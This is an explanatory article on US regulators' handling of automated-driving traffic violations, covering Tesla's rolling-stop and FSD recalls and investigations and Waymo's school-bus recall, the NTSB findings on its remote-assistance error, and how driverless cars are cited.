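Tesla released the function to a limited group of early testers on 20 October 2020, in firmware version 2020.40.4.10. An early 2022 Insurance Journal article gives the date only as "Oct. 20", which could be misread as 2021, but Tesla's report and the version number both indicate 2020.

Few cars could have used the function for most of the following year. FSD Beta was in a few thousand US cars at the end of September 2021 and nearly 60,000 by late January 2022. By then, the rolling stop had attracted attention on social media, and NHTSA had begun asking questions about it.

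Tesla met the agency on 10 and 19 January 2022 to discuss the function and its operating conditions. It decided on a recall on 20 January and filed its report a week later. The recall covered 53,822 US vehicles. Tesla estimated that all of them had the defect, although a car could make a rolling stop only if its driver had enabled the function. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality*, Tesla also mentions Canadian cars and claims to have issued the recall "proactively", although it made the decision the day after its second meeting with the agency.

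The remedy was a software update, version 2021.44.30.15, that disabled the rolling stop. Tesla planned to start sending it to cars over the internet in early February, so owners did not have to visit a workshop. Because the cars already made a full stop whenever a condition failed, Tesla didn't need to develop any new behaviour. In the reconstruction above, permanently setting `enabled` to false would have the same effect.

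### A state offence and a federal defect

In the United States, state law determines whether a driver may roll through a stop sign. Police can fine a driver who does so illegally, but the fine doesn't change the software in anyone else's car.

NHTSA enforces federal vehicle safety law, not stop signs. Under that law, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect has to notify the agency and the owners and remedy the defect. In *Vehicle May Fail to Stop at Stop Sign* (2022), the letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA reminded Tesla that it could not sell an affected vehicle until it had applied the remedy, and that it had to submit eight quarterly progress reports.

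Tesla's rolling-stop software did what its engineers intended, and Tesla gave the function's design as the cause of the defect. According to Insurance Journal, NHTSA held that the law covers defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety, including "intentional design choices that are unsafe". The agency didn't have to wait for a crash, because the standard covers risk as well as harm that has already happened.

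State traffic law therefore mattered only indirectly. In its letter, NHTSA didn't cite any state's traffic code or accuse Tesla of breaking one. It wrote one sentence on the consequence of the defect, stating that failing to stop at a stop sign can increase the risk of a crash. A law requiring a full stop can support that claim, since legislators presumably consider stopping safer, but it doesn't measure the risk.

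Tesla also had little reason to resist the recall. The update required no repairs, and drivers who had enabled the function lost only a few seconds at some junctions. NHTSA never had to prove in court that the rolling stop was unreasonably dangerous, so the recall doesn't establish how much evidence such proof would require.

NHTSA's principle is hard to apply consistently. A setting that lets a car exceed the speed limit is also an intentional design choice that conflicts with state law, yet Tesla still offers driving profiles that follow faster traffic. If NHTSA treated every programmed violation as a defect, Tesla would have to remove those profiles too. Otherwise, the agency needs a way to decide which violations are dangerous enough to count as defects.

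### How dangerous was the rolling stop?

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on Twitter that "there were no safety issues". He said the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if it had a clear view and there were no cars or pedestrians. This may fairly describe typical behaviour, but the function allowed almost three times that speed.

A car that responds in half a second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared needs about half a metre to stop from 2 mph and about 2 metres from 5.6 mph. Both distances are short, which supports Musk's argument as long as the car detects the danger.

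A full stop mainly gives the car and its driver more time to look. A car that brakes from 2.5 metres per second to a standstill and immediately accelerates back to that speed, both at 2 metres per second squared, takes 2.5 seconds to cover about 3 metres. It would cover the same distance in 1.25 seconds if it kept rolling. In the extra 1.25 seconds, a driver running the stop sign on the crossing road at 30 mph covers about 17 metres and may come into view. The extra time helps most in cases the guard handles worst, such as when the cameras detect a cyclist late.

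The rolling stop may also have made the software harder for drivers to supervise. If a car always stops at stop signs, the driver can take a failure to stop as a warning that it has missed the sign. With the rolling stop enabled, the car could be rolling through the line either because the software had classified the junction as clear or because it had not recognised the sign.

Tesla reported no known crashes, injuries or warranty claims linked to the function. This is weak evidence of safety because neither Tesla nor NHTSA gave the number of rolling stops the cars had made. When *n* independent attempts produce no crash, the true crash rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. A million rolling stops without a crash would therefore be consistent with a rate of up to about three per million. Tesla's record also came mostly from a small group of testers, who may have watched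 the car more closely than later users.

The prevalence of rolling stops doesn't show that they are safe either. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports a claim by Ashok Elluswamy, then head of Tesla's Autopilot software team, that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. He was citing Tesla's own data, and the percentage depends heavily on what counts as a stop. If the figure is right, almost every crash at a stop sign will involve a driver who didn't stop, even if stopping makes no difference to safety. To learn whether it does, researchers would have to compare crashes or near misses per passage between drivers who stopped and drivers who rolled through, preferably at the same junctions and similar traffic levels.

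*A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026) reports a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on. The headline doesn't specify whether the system was Full Self-Driving or Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system. The crash is evidence of what can happen when neither the software nor the driver stops for a sign, but crashes like it provide little evidence about cars that slow to walking pace after checking for other road users.

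The recall is easier to defend as a precaution than as a response to harm, because nobody had shown that the function caused crashes. But it saved only a second or two per junction, so even a small added risk could count as unreasonable.

### The recall of February 2023

A year later, a much larger recall also involved stop signs. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) covers 362,758 vehicles, every car that had FSD Beta or was about to receive it. On 25 January 2023, NHTSA told Tesla about potential problems in four situations and asked it to file a recall. After several more meetings, Tesla announced the recall "while not concurring with the agency's analysis".

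The four situations were:

- driving through certain intersections on a "stale" yellow light, one that has been yellow for some time;
- how long the car appeared to stand still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the intersection;
- adjusting speed where the limit changes, taking into account the driver's own speed setting;
- changing out of a turn-only lane in order to drive straight on.

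Tesla conceded that in these "rare circumstances" the car could violate "local traffic laws or customs" before some drivers intervened. The word "customs" is unusual in a defect report, but it fits the second situation because a stop that looks too short to an observer may still be legal.

The public descriptions of that problem differ, however. Tesla described cars that stopped too briefly, while *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta* (Krisher, 2023) lists failing to come to a complete stop among the problems in NHTSA's notice. If NHTSA was right, disabling the programmed rolling stop was not enough to make the cars stop completely at every sign. The software could still have missed a sign, for example, or released the brake too early.

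NHTSA had found the problems in its own tests. This time it explicitly connected traffic law with the defect standard, concluding that the software created an unreasonable safety risk "based on insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". Tesla had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, but knew of no injuries or deaths.

The remedy was again a software update, but a much less specific one. In 2022, Tesla had promised to disable a named function. This time it promised to "improve how FSD Beta negotiates certain driving maneuvers", without giving a minimum standing time or any other number. Outsiders can test whether a car still rolls through an all-way stop under the seven conditions, but it is much harder to test whether a car has improved enough without a published target.

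Raj Rajkumar, a professor of computer engineering at Carnegie Mellon University, doubted that an update could solve all the problems, because Tesla relied on cameras and artificial intelligence and "cameras can miss a lot of things". He also questioned whether NHTSA would require tests before Tesla released the update. The agency replied that it works closely with manufacturers to ensure that remedies are adequate.

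Musk called the word "recall" for a software update "anachronistic and just flat wrong!", and the word does suggest a trip to the workshop. But a recall legally requires formal notice to owners, restricts sales until the defect is remedied, and leaves a public record of what the manufacturer changed. Without Tesla's January 2022 report, outsiders would probably not know the seven conditions for a rolling stop.

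### The investigation opened in October 2025

On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, into traffic violations by Teslas using Full Self-Driving. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) estimates that the investigation covers about 2.88 million vehicles. The agency had 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. According to Insurance Journal (2025), a recall could follow if the agency finds a safety risk.

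Most of the reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes meant for oncoming traffic. In six reported crashes, the car entered an intersection on red and collided with other vehicles, though at least some of those cars seem to have stopped completely first. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. Tesla has since acted to address the problem there.

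Other reports describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane. This resembles the fourth situation in the 2023 recall, except that the car there was changing out of the lane. The similarity raises the question of whether the 2023 update worked, but readers can't tell from these reports because Tesla has since replaced much of the software.

The agency's argument has also changed. In 2022, the defect was a function that Tesla had designed to break a rule. In the new investigation, NHTSA holds the driver responsible for obeying traffic law at all times, so it asks whether the software's unexpected actions "forestall the driver's supervision." For example, if a car waiting at a red light suddenly sets off, an attentive driver may have no time to brake before it enters the intersection. On this view, the violation is dangerous in large part because it comes without warning.

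In December 2025, NHTSA asked Tesla for detailed records. By then the agency had 62 complaints from the public, up from 44 in October. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) defines the alleged defect as responding to signals, signs or lane markings in a way that may violate traffic law, or failing to warn the driver adequately of what the car is about to do. This definition covers stop signs, although the listed examples concern red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and railroad crossings.

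For each crash, NHTSA wanted a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. It had to include what the software perceived, whether that conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what it showed the driver. Such a timeline could distinguish perception errors, such as failing to recognise a red light, from planning errors, such as recognising the light and driving on anyway, which need a different remedy.

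Tesla had until 19 January 2026 to respond. Failing to answer fully can lead to penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The traffic-violation investigation has apparently not moved beyond its first stage. A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after a crash on 13 October 2026, lists its opening but no upgrade, recall or closure. In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded another investigation of Full Self-Driving to an engineering analysis, the next stage. But NHTSA describes that one as covering how the system handles reduced visibility, and Electrek lists the traffic-violation investigation separately.

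A related question arises with Tesla's driverless taxis, which have no supervising driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that they exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) gives an estimate of 1,000 vehicles and lists no reported crashes. The agency has not decided whether to grant the petition. If it investigates, Tesla won't be able to argue that a driver should have corrected the car's speed.

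### Removing a behaviour from a learned planner

Between the 2023 recall and the 2025 investigation, Tesla began moving to a system trained end to end, in which a neural network learns to drive from camera video, without hand-written rules for each situation. Musk demonstrated this system, version 12, on a livestreamed drive through Palo Alto in August 2023. According to Kothari, he claimed that version 11 had over 300,000 lines of C++ control code and that version 12 had almost none, including no line that made the car stop at a stop sign.

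During the drive, the car slowed at a stop sign but crossed the painted line without stopping. This was 18 months after Tesla had disabled the programmed rolling stop. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to stop because regulators insisted on it. The drive shows that a learned planner can acquire a behaviour that its developers have already removed from the code. Because the software was unreleased, the drive doesn't show how often the version customers received made the same mistake.

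If Elluswamy's 0.5% is correct, a million recorded approaches to stop signs would contain only about 5,000 full stops. Developers would have to give these extra weight or add lawful demonstrations, then retrain the network. Retraining could also affect other behaviour. For instance, a car that has learned from many more full stops might start stopping at give-way signs, where the driver behind doesn't expect it.

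A network is also harder to check than the guard. An engineer can read the guard's code and confirm that no path leads to a rolling stop, although the car may still miss the sign. A network has to be tested statistically. By the same calculation as before, developers would need about 3,000 independent approaches without a rolling stop to be 95% confident that the car rolls through fewer than one sign in 1,000. They would have to include hidden signs, bad weather and unusual junctions, and repeat the test after every retraining.

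Developers could restore some of the old simplicity by applying a hard constraint for stop lines to the network's output. They could then change that constraint without retraining the network. Musk's description of version 12 suggests that Tesla wanted to avoid such hand-written rules, although it may have kept some checks that he didn't mention.

Learned planners also make it harder to identify what a recall has changed. In its 2025 request, NHTSA asked Tesla to list every modification related to the alleged violations, the reason for each, its expected effect on safety and whether Tesla intended to file a recall for it. For the rolling stop, Tesla could name one function and the release that disabled it. Retraining a network may reduce red-light violations while slightly changing thousands of other decisions, so Tesla would have to show the improvement through tests and driving records.

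## Waymo's school-bus recall and the violations that followed it

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 driverless cars because some of them had driven past school buses that were stopped for children. The company had already identified and corrected a cause, but its cars kept passing stopped buses. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the remedy was adequate.

### What the car has to determine

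All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The stop arm is a small stop sign that swings out from the driver's side of the bus. Most of the documented violations happened in Austin, Texas, where state law requires drivers from both directions to stop before reaching the bus. They may go again when the bus moves off, its driver signals them on, or its signals are off. Drivers on the other side of a divided road don't have to stop.

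To apply this rule, the software needs to answer four questions:

| Question | Why it can be difficult |
|---|---|
| Is this a school bus? | Models differ, and the car may see only one side of the bus |
| Are its signals active? | The lights flash, so they are dark in some camera images, and other vehicles can hide them |
| Does the law apply on this side of the road? | The map must show whether a barrier or strip of land divides the road |
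| When may the car move again? | The software has to keep track of the signals for as long as the bus stands there |

In temporal logic, the core of the rule could be:

$$G\big((\text{bus}\wedge\text{signals}\wedge\text{applies})\Rightarrow\neg\text{pass}\big)$$

This means the car never drives past a school bus while the bus's signals are active and the law applies. A driver who has stopped and given way at an ordinary stop sign may go, but one who has stopped for a school bus must wait until its signals change. Kris Hafezizadeh, who runs transport for the Austin school district, complained that Waymo's cars treated a school bus like a stop sign and that some didn't stop at all (School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). A car that stops for three seconds and then passes the bus while its signals are still active would satisfy the German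 stop-sign formula but break this one.

The formula permits the car to go as soon as "signals" is false. If a lorry hides the lights for a second and the software treats them as off, the car can drive on while children are crossing. The software must therefore treat the signals as active until it detects that they have been switched off.

Engineers must also decide when "signals" becomes true. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the behaviour under investigation includes passing a bus whose stop arm has only begun to extend. A predicate that waited for a fully extended arm would miss such cases.

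### Cars that stopped and then drove on

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street on the right of a stopped school bus. It stopped, then steered round the front of the bus, close to students getting off. It passed the crossing arm, a bar that extends from the front of the bus to keep children from walking too close to the vehicle. The Waymo then turned left and drove down the road past the stop arm on the other side of the bus.

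NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) puts the distance Waymo's cars were covering at about two million miles a week and describes earlier, similar incidents as likely.

Waymo said that the bus partly blocked a driveway and that the car couldn't see the bus's lights or stop sign, according to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*. From that position, the software would have had to infer from the crossing arm and the students that the signals were probably on.

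Waymo gave a different cause in its recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software includes features to keep the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released a version with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and deployed it widely in mid-September. With these predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

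Both rules are reasonable, but any sensible rulebook would rank staying stopped for a school bus above not obstructing it, and Waymo's remedy established this order. The features that avoid obstruction predated the August release, so the conflict had probably been possible for some time, and the new predictions made it common. A test of how accurately the software predicted other vehicles' movements might have shown an improvement even as the car's behaviour at school buses got worse.

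Waymo's monitoring found the first known case, also on 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and passed it before the stop arm had retracted. In October, engineers identified the cause while investigating an increase in such events. The company installed the corrected software between 5 and 17 November.

This cause probably doesn't explain every violation. Waymo linked it to 12 citations, from 25 September to 14 November, but the Austin school district had counted 19 violations by 20 November. Some videos show cars that stopped briefly and then drove round the bus, which fits Waymo's account. NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes others in which the car drove past the first stop arm and stopped abruptly beside the bus. This looks more like late detection than a decision to clear the way. Atlanta's schools count their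 violations from May 2025, and software released in August can't have caused any that happened that spring.

### The recall and the changing totals

The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In late October 2025, it contacted Waymo about a dozen violations and asked for $2,100 in civil fines, according to Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025). Waymo replied on 5 November that software updates were in place. In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) objected that five more violations had occurred after that reply. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

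Those five violations are weak evidence that the update failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November and some of the cars may have had the old software.

On 24 November, the director of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned to file a recall for it (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's Safety Board decided on 2 December to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December. The recall formally recorded the November software update and added no further change. Waymo owns all the cars, so there were no customers to notify. School officials and some news reports mention the update and the recall as if they were separate attempts to solve the problem.

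The later totals come from the school districts, as reported in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) and Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026).

| Date of count or report | City | Total violations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late October 2025 | Austin | 12 | Hoodline |
| 20 November 2025 | Austin | 19 | Austin ISD |
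| 1 December 2025 | Austin | 20 | CBS News |
| 5 December 2025 | Atlanta | 6 | CBS News |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin | 24 | FOX 7 Austin |
| 29 January 2026 | Austin | 23 | Blad |
| 29 January 2026 | Atlanta | 9 | Blad |

The January figures for Austin differ slightly. *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* (The Independent, 2026) reports that a review of the bus videos found at least 22 violations. More importantly, the school district dated the latest four to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, after every car had the new software.

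On 23 January 2026, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry. It can't order a company to do anything, but companies usually adopt its recommendations (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). CBS News reported in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* that the inquiry was expected to take 12 to 14 months, so the final report is due in early 2027.

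### The remote agent's answer on 12 January 2026

The NTSB has published preliminary findings on one of these violations in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The street has two through lanes in each direction and a left-turn lane, but no divider, so traffic from both directions had to stop. The weather was clear and the road was dry.

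An empty Waymo car was coming the other way, and the events followed in this order:

1. The Waymo car stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.
3. The Waymo software sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus in the eastbound lane to the right of the Waymo car.
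5. A remote agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

In all, six vehicles passed the bus. Nobody was hurt.

The software's rule may have been correct. In the formula above, the agent's answer makes "bus" or "signals" false, so the formula no longer forbids the car to pass. A runtime monitor that relied on the same answer would not have reported a violation. To catch the mistake, it would have needed other evidence, such as the car's own camera images of the stop arms. The priority order that Waymo corrected in November could not have prevented this error, because it doesn't affect how the software determines whether the signals are on. The same release included other improvements around school buses, but Waymo's recall report doesn't describe them.

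The wording of the question may have contributed, because "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Separate questions about the bus and the signals would have made a wrong answer to either easier to compare with what the car had detected. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No" or what they could see.

A developer can also decide how much to trust an agent's answer. Suppose passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for a bus unnecessarily. The car should then pass only if the probability of active signals is below about 1 in 1,000. If the car's sensors leave that probability at 50%, and agents answer wrongly 1% of the time, one "No" reduces it to 1%, which is ten times too high. A second, independent "No" would reduce it to about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are illustrative, and two agents watching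 the same unclear video might well make the same mistake. The car also could have waited, since it had no passenger to delay.

Other drivers' behaviour may also have contributed. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), a Reuters report, says passing cars prompted the software to ask for help, although the NTSB gives only the order of events. Drivers often pass school buses illegally, so their movements are poor evidence of whether a bus's signals are on, even though they help predict who will go next at a four-way stop.

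NHTSA had asked about such cases almost six weeks earlier, in a request dated 3 December. It asked what role remote assistance plays and what criteria the software or an agent uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus. A Senate investigation has since raised wider concerns about driverless-car companies' use of remote operators, according to School Bus Fleet.

### Did the remedy work?

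Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March 2026. On 6 November, NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall remedy was adequate, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The query replaces the investigation opened in October 2025. The agency found that "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date Waymo gave for completing the fix, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (2026).

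The fix clearly didn't end the violations, but this finding doesn't prove that it had no effect, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. At Austin's average of 1.5 violations a week, there were about 20 in the 13 weeks before the update was complete. If the rate had then fallen to 0.6 a week, the next 35 school weeks would still have produced about 21, a majority of the total.

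NHTSA's total would help settle how much the rate changed, but it is confidential. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's filing, reports that NHTSA lists eight citations from the Austin district and also withholds Waymo's own count. News reports from November 2026 still give the totals from late 2025, 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, so they can't support a claim about what happened after the fix.

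Waymo responded that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). If correct, this is encouraging, particularly for the weeks after schools reopened in August. But few school buses run in the summer, and violations can go uncited because a car can pass a bus that has no camera without anyone reporting it.

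By mid-November 2026, NHTSA had not reached a conclusion in its query, which could lead to a new or larger recall. To judge the remedy, the agency will need to separate violations by cause, because the update may have corrected the conflict over obstructing buses while cars kept passing buses for other reasons.

### Better than human drivers?

In December 2025, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the November update had improved the cars' performance around school buses to "a level better than human drivers" (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). He repeated the claim in January, after the new violations.

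Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. By mid-January, the Austin district had issued more than 7,000 citations that school year for passing its buses, 24 of them to Waymo. On East Oltorf Street, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers.

But these totals don't show who drives better. Waymo received about one in 290 of the citations, so its cars did better than average only if they made up more than one in 290 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin. A fair comparison would measure violations per encounter with a stopped bus, for Waymo and for human drivers, at the same times and on similar roads. Peña said the cars have thousands of school-bus encounters a week nationwide, but the calculation requires a more precise figure for Austin alone.

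NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus. Waymo's Safety Board reviewed rates of illegal passing by human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the recall report doesn't include those rates.

The dated violations suggest some improvement in Austin after the update. About five occurred in the eight weeks to 12 January. Excluding the Thanksgiving and winter holidays, that is roughly one per school week, down from 1.5 before the update. With so few cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

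Waymo also points out that its cars have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do, and that none of the school-bus violations led to a collision. The crash record is relevant to safety, but it doesn't measure whether the cars obey the school-bus law. The absence of collisions is also weak evidence, because 24 passings without one are consistent with a collision rate of up to about one in eight, by the same calculation as for Tesla's rolling stops.

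Waymo published a specific comparison with a human driver for another incident. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child who had run out from behind a double-parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Outsiders can examine and dispute a model like this, but they can't check the claim about school buses until Waymo publishes the figures behind it.

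### Who gets the ticket?

In Austin, software selects possible violations from school-bus camera footage, staff at the camera company filter them, and school district police decide whether the law was broken. If it was, the police mail a citation to the vehicle's registered owner, which for a driverless taxi is Waymo, so they don't need to identify a driver.

When police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they couldn't write a ticket because there was no driver. Rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026 let police cite the company, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). The officer describes the alleged violation in a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance, which the manufacturer has to pass on to the DMV.

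Such a notice matters mainly because the DMV also issues the permits that driverless cars need, and a permit restriction affects a company of Waymo's size far more than a fine of a few hundred dollars. On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state after repeated incidents in construction zones and the attempt to pass highway police in San Francisco. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June over construction zones, so here too violations continued after a software fix.

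A citation can be a useful test case for a developer. Engineers can match its time and place with the car's own records, and the video shows what the signals were doing. The video is especially valuable when the car's records are wrong. In the East Oltorf Street incident, the remote agent had answered that there were no active signals, so a search of Waymo's logs for cars that passed buses with active signals might have missed the case, but the bus's cameras recorded the stop arms independently.

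The remedy depends on why the car passed the bus, which a citation doesn't explain. A car that can't recognise a particular pattern of lights needs better perception, while one that gives too much weight to avoiding obstructing a bus needs a different priority order. In December 2025, the Austin district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes for a four-hour test, and the company used two cars to collect data on their light patterns. Hafezizadeh said two or three more violations followed. More data on lights may well improve detection, but it wouldn't correct a mistaken answer from a remote agent.

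About 98% of the people and companies cited in the first semester didn't receive a second citation. Waymo had received 24 that school year by mid-January. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Waymo receives the citations for a whole fleet, which meets many more buses than one private car does. Still, developers often present shared software as an advantage because one correction can reach every car within days, whereas each human driver has to learn separately, but this advantage depends on finding the right correction.

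Until the cause is found, Waymo has to decide whether to keep driving. The Austin district asked it to stop from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon, about eight hours a day, and Waymo refused. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, safety engineer Koopman asks what criteria a company should use once there is proof that its software keeps breaking a traffic law. He points out that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars. With a person ready to brake at each school bus, the service could have continued during those hours while engineers looked for the remaining causes.
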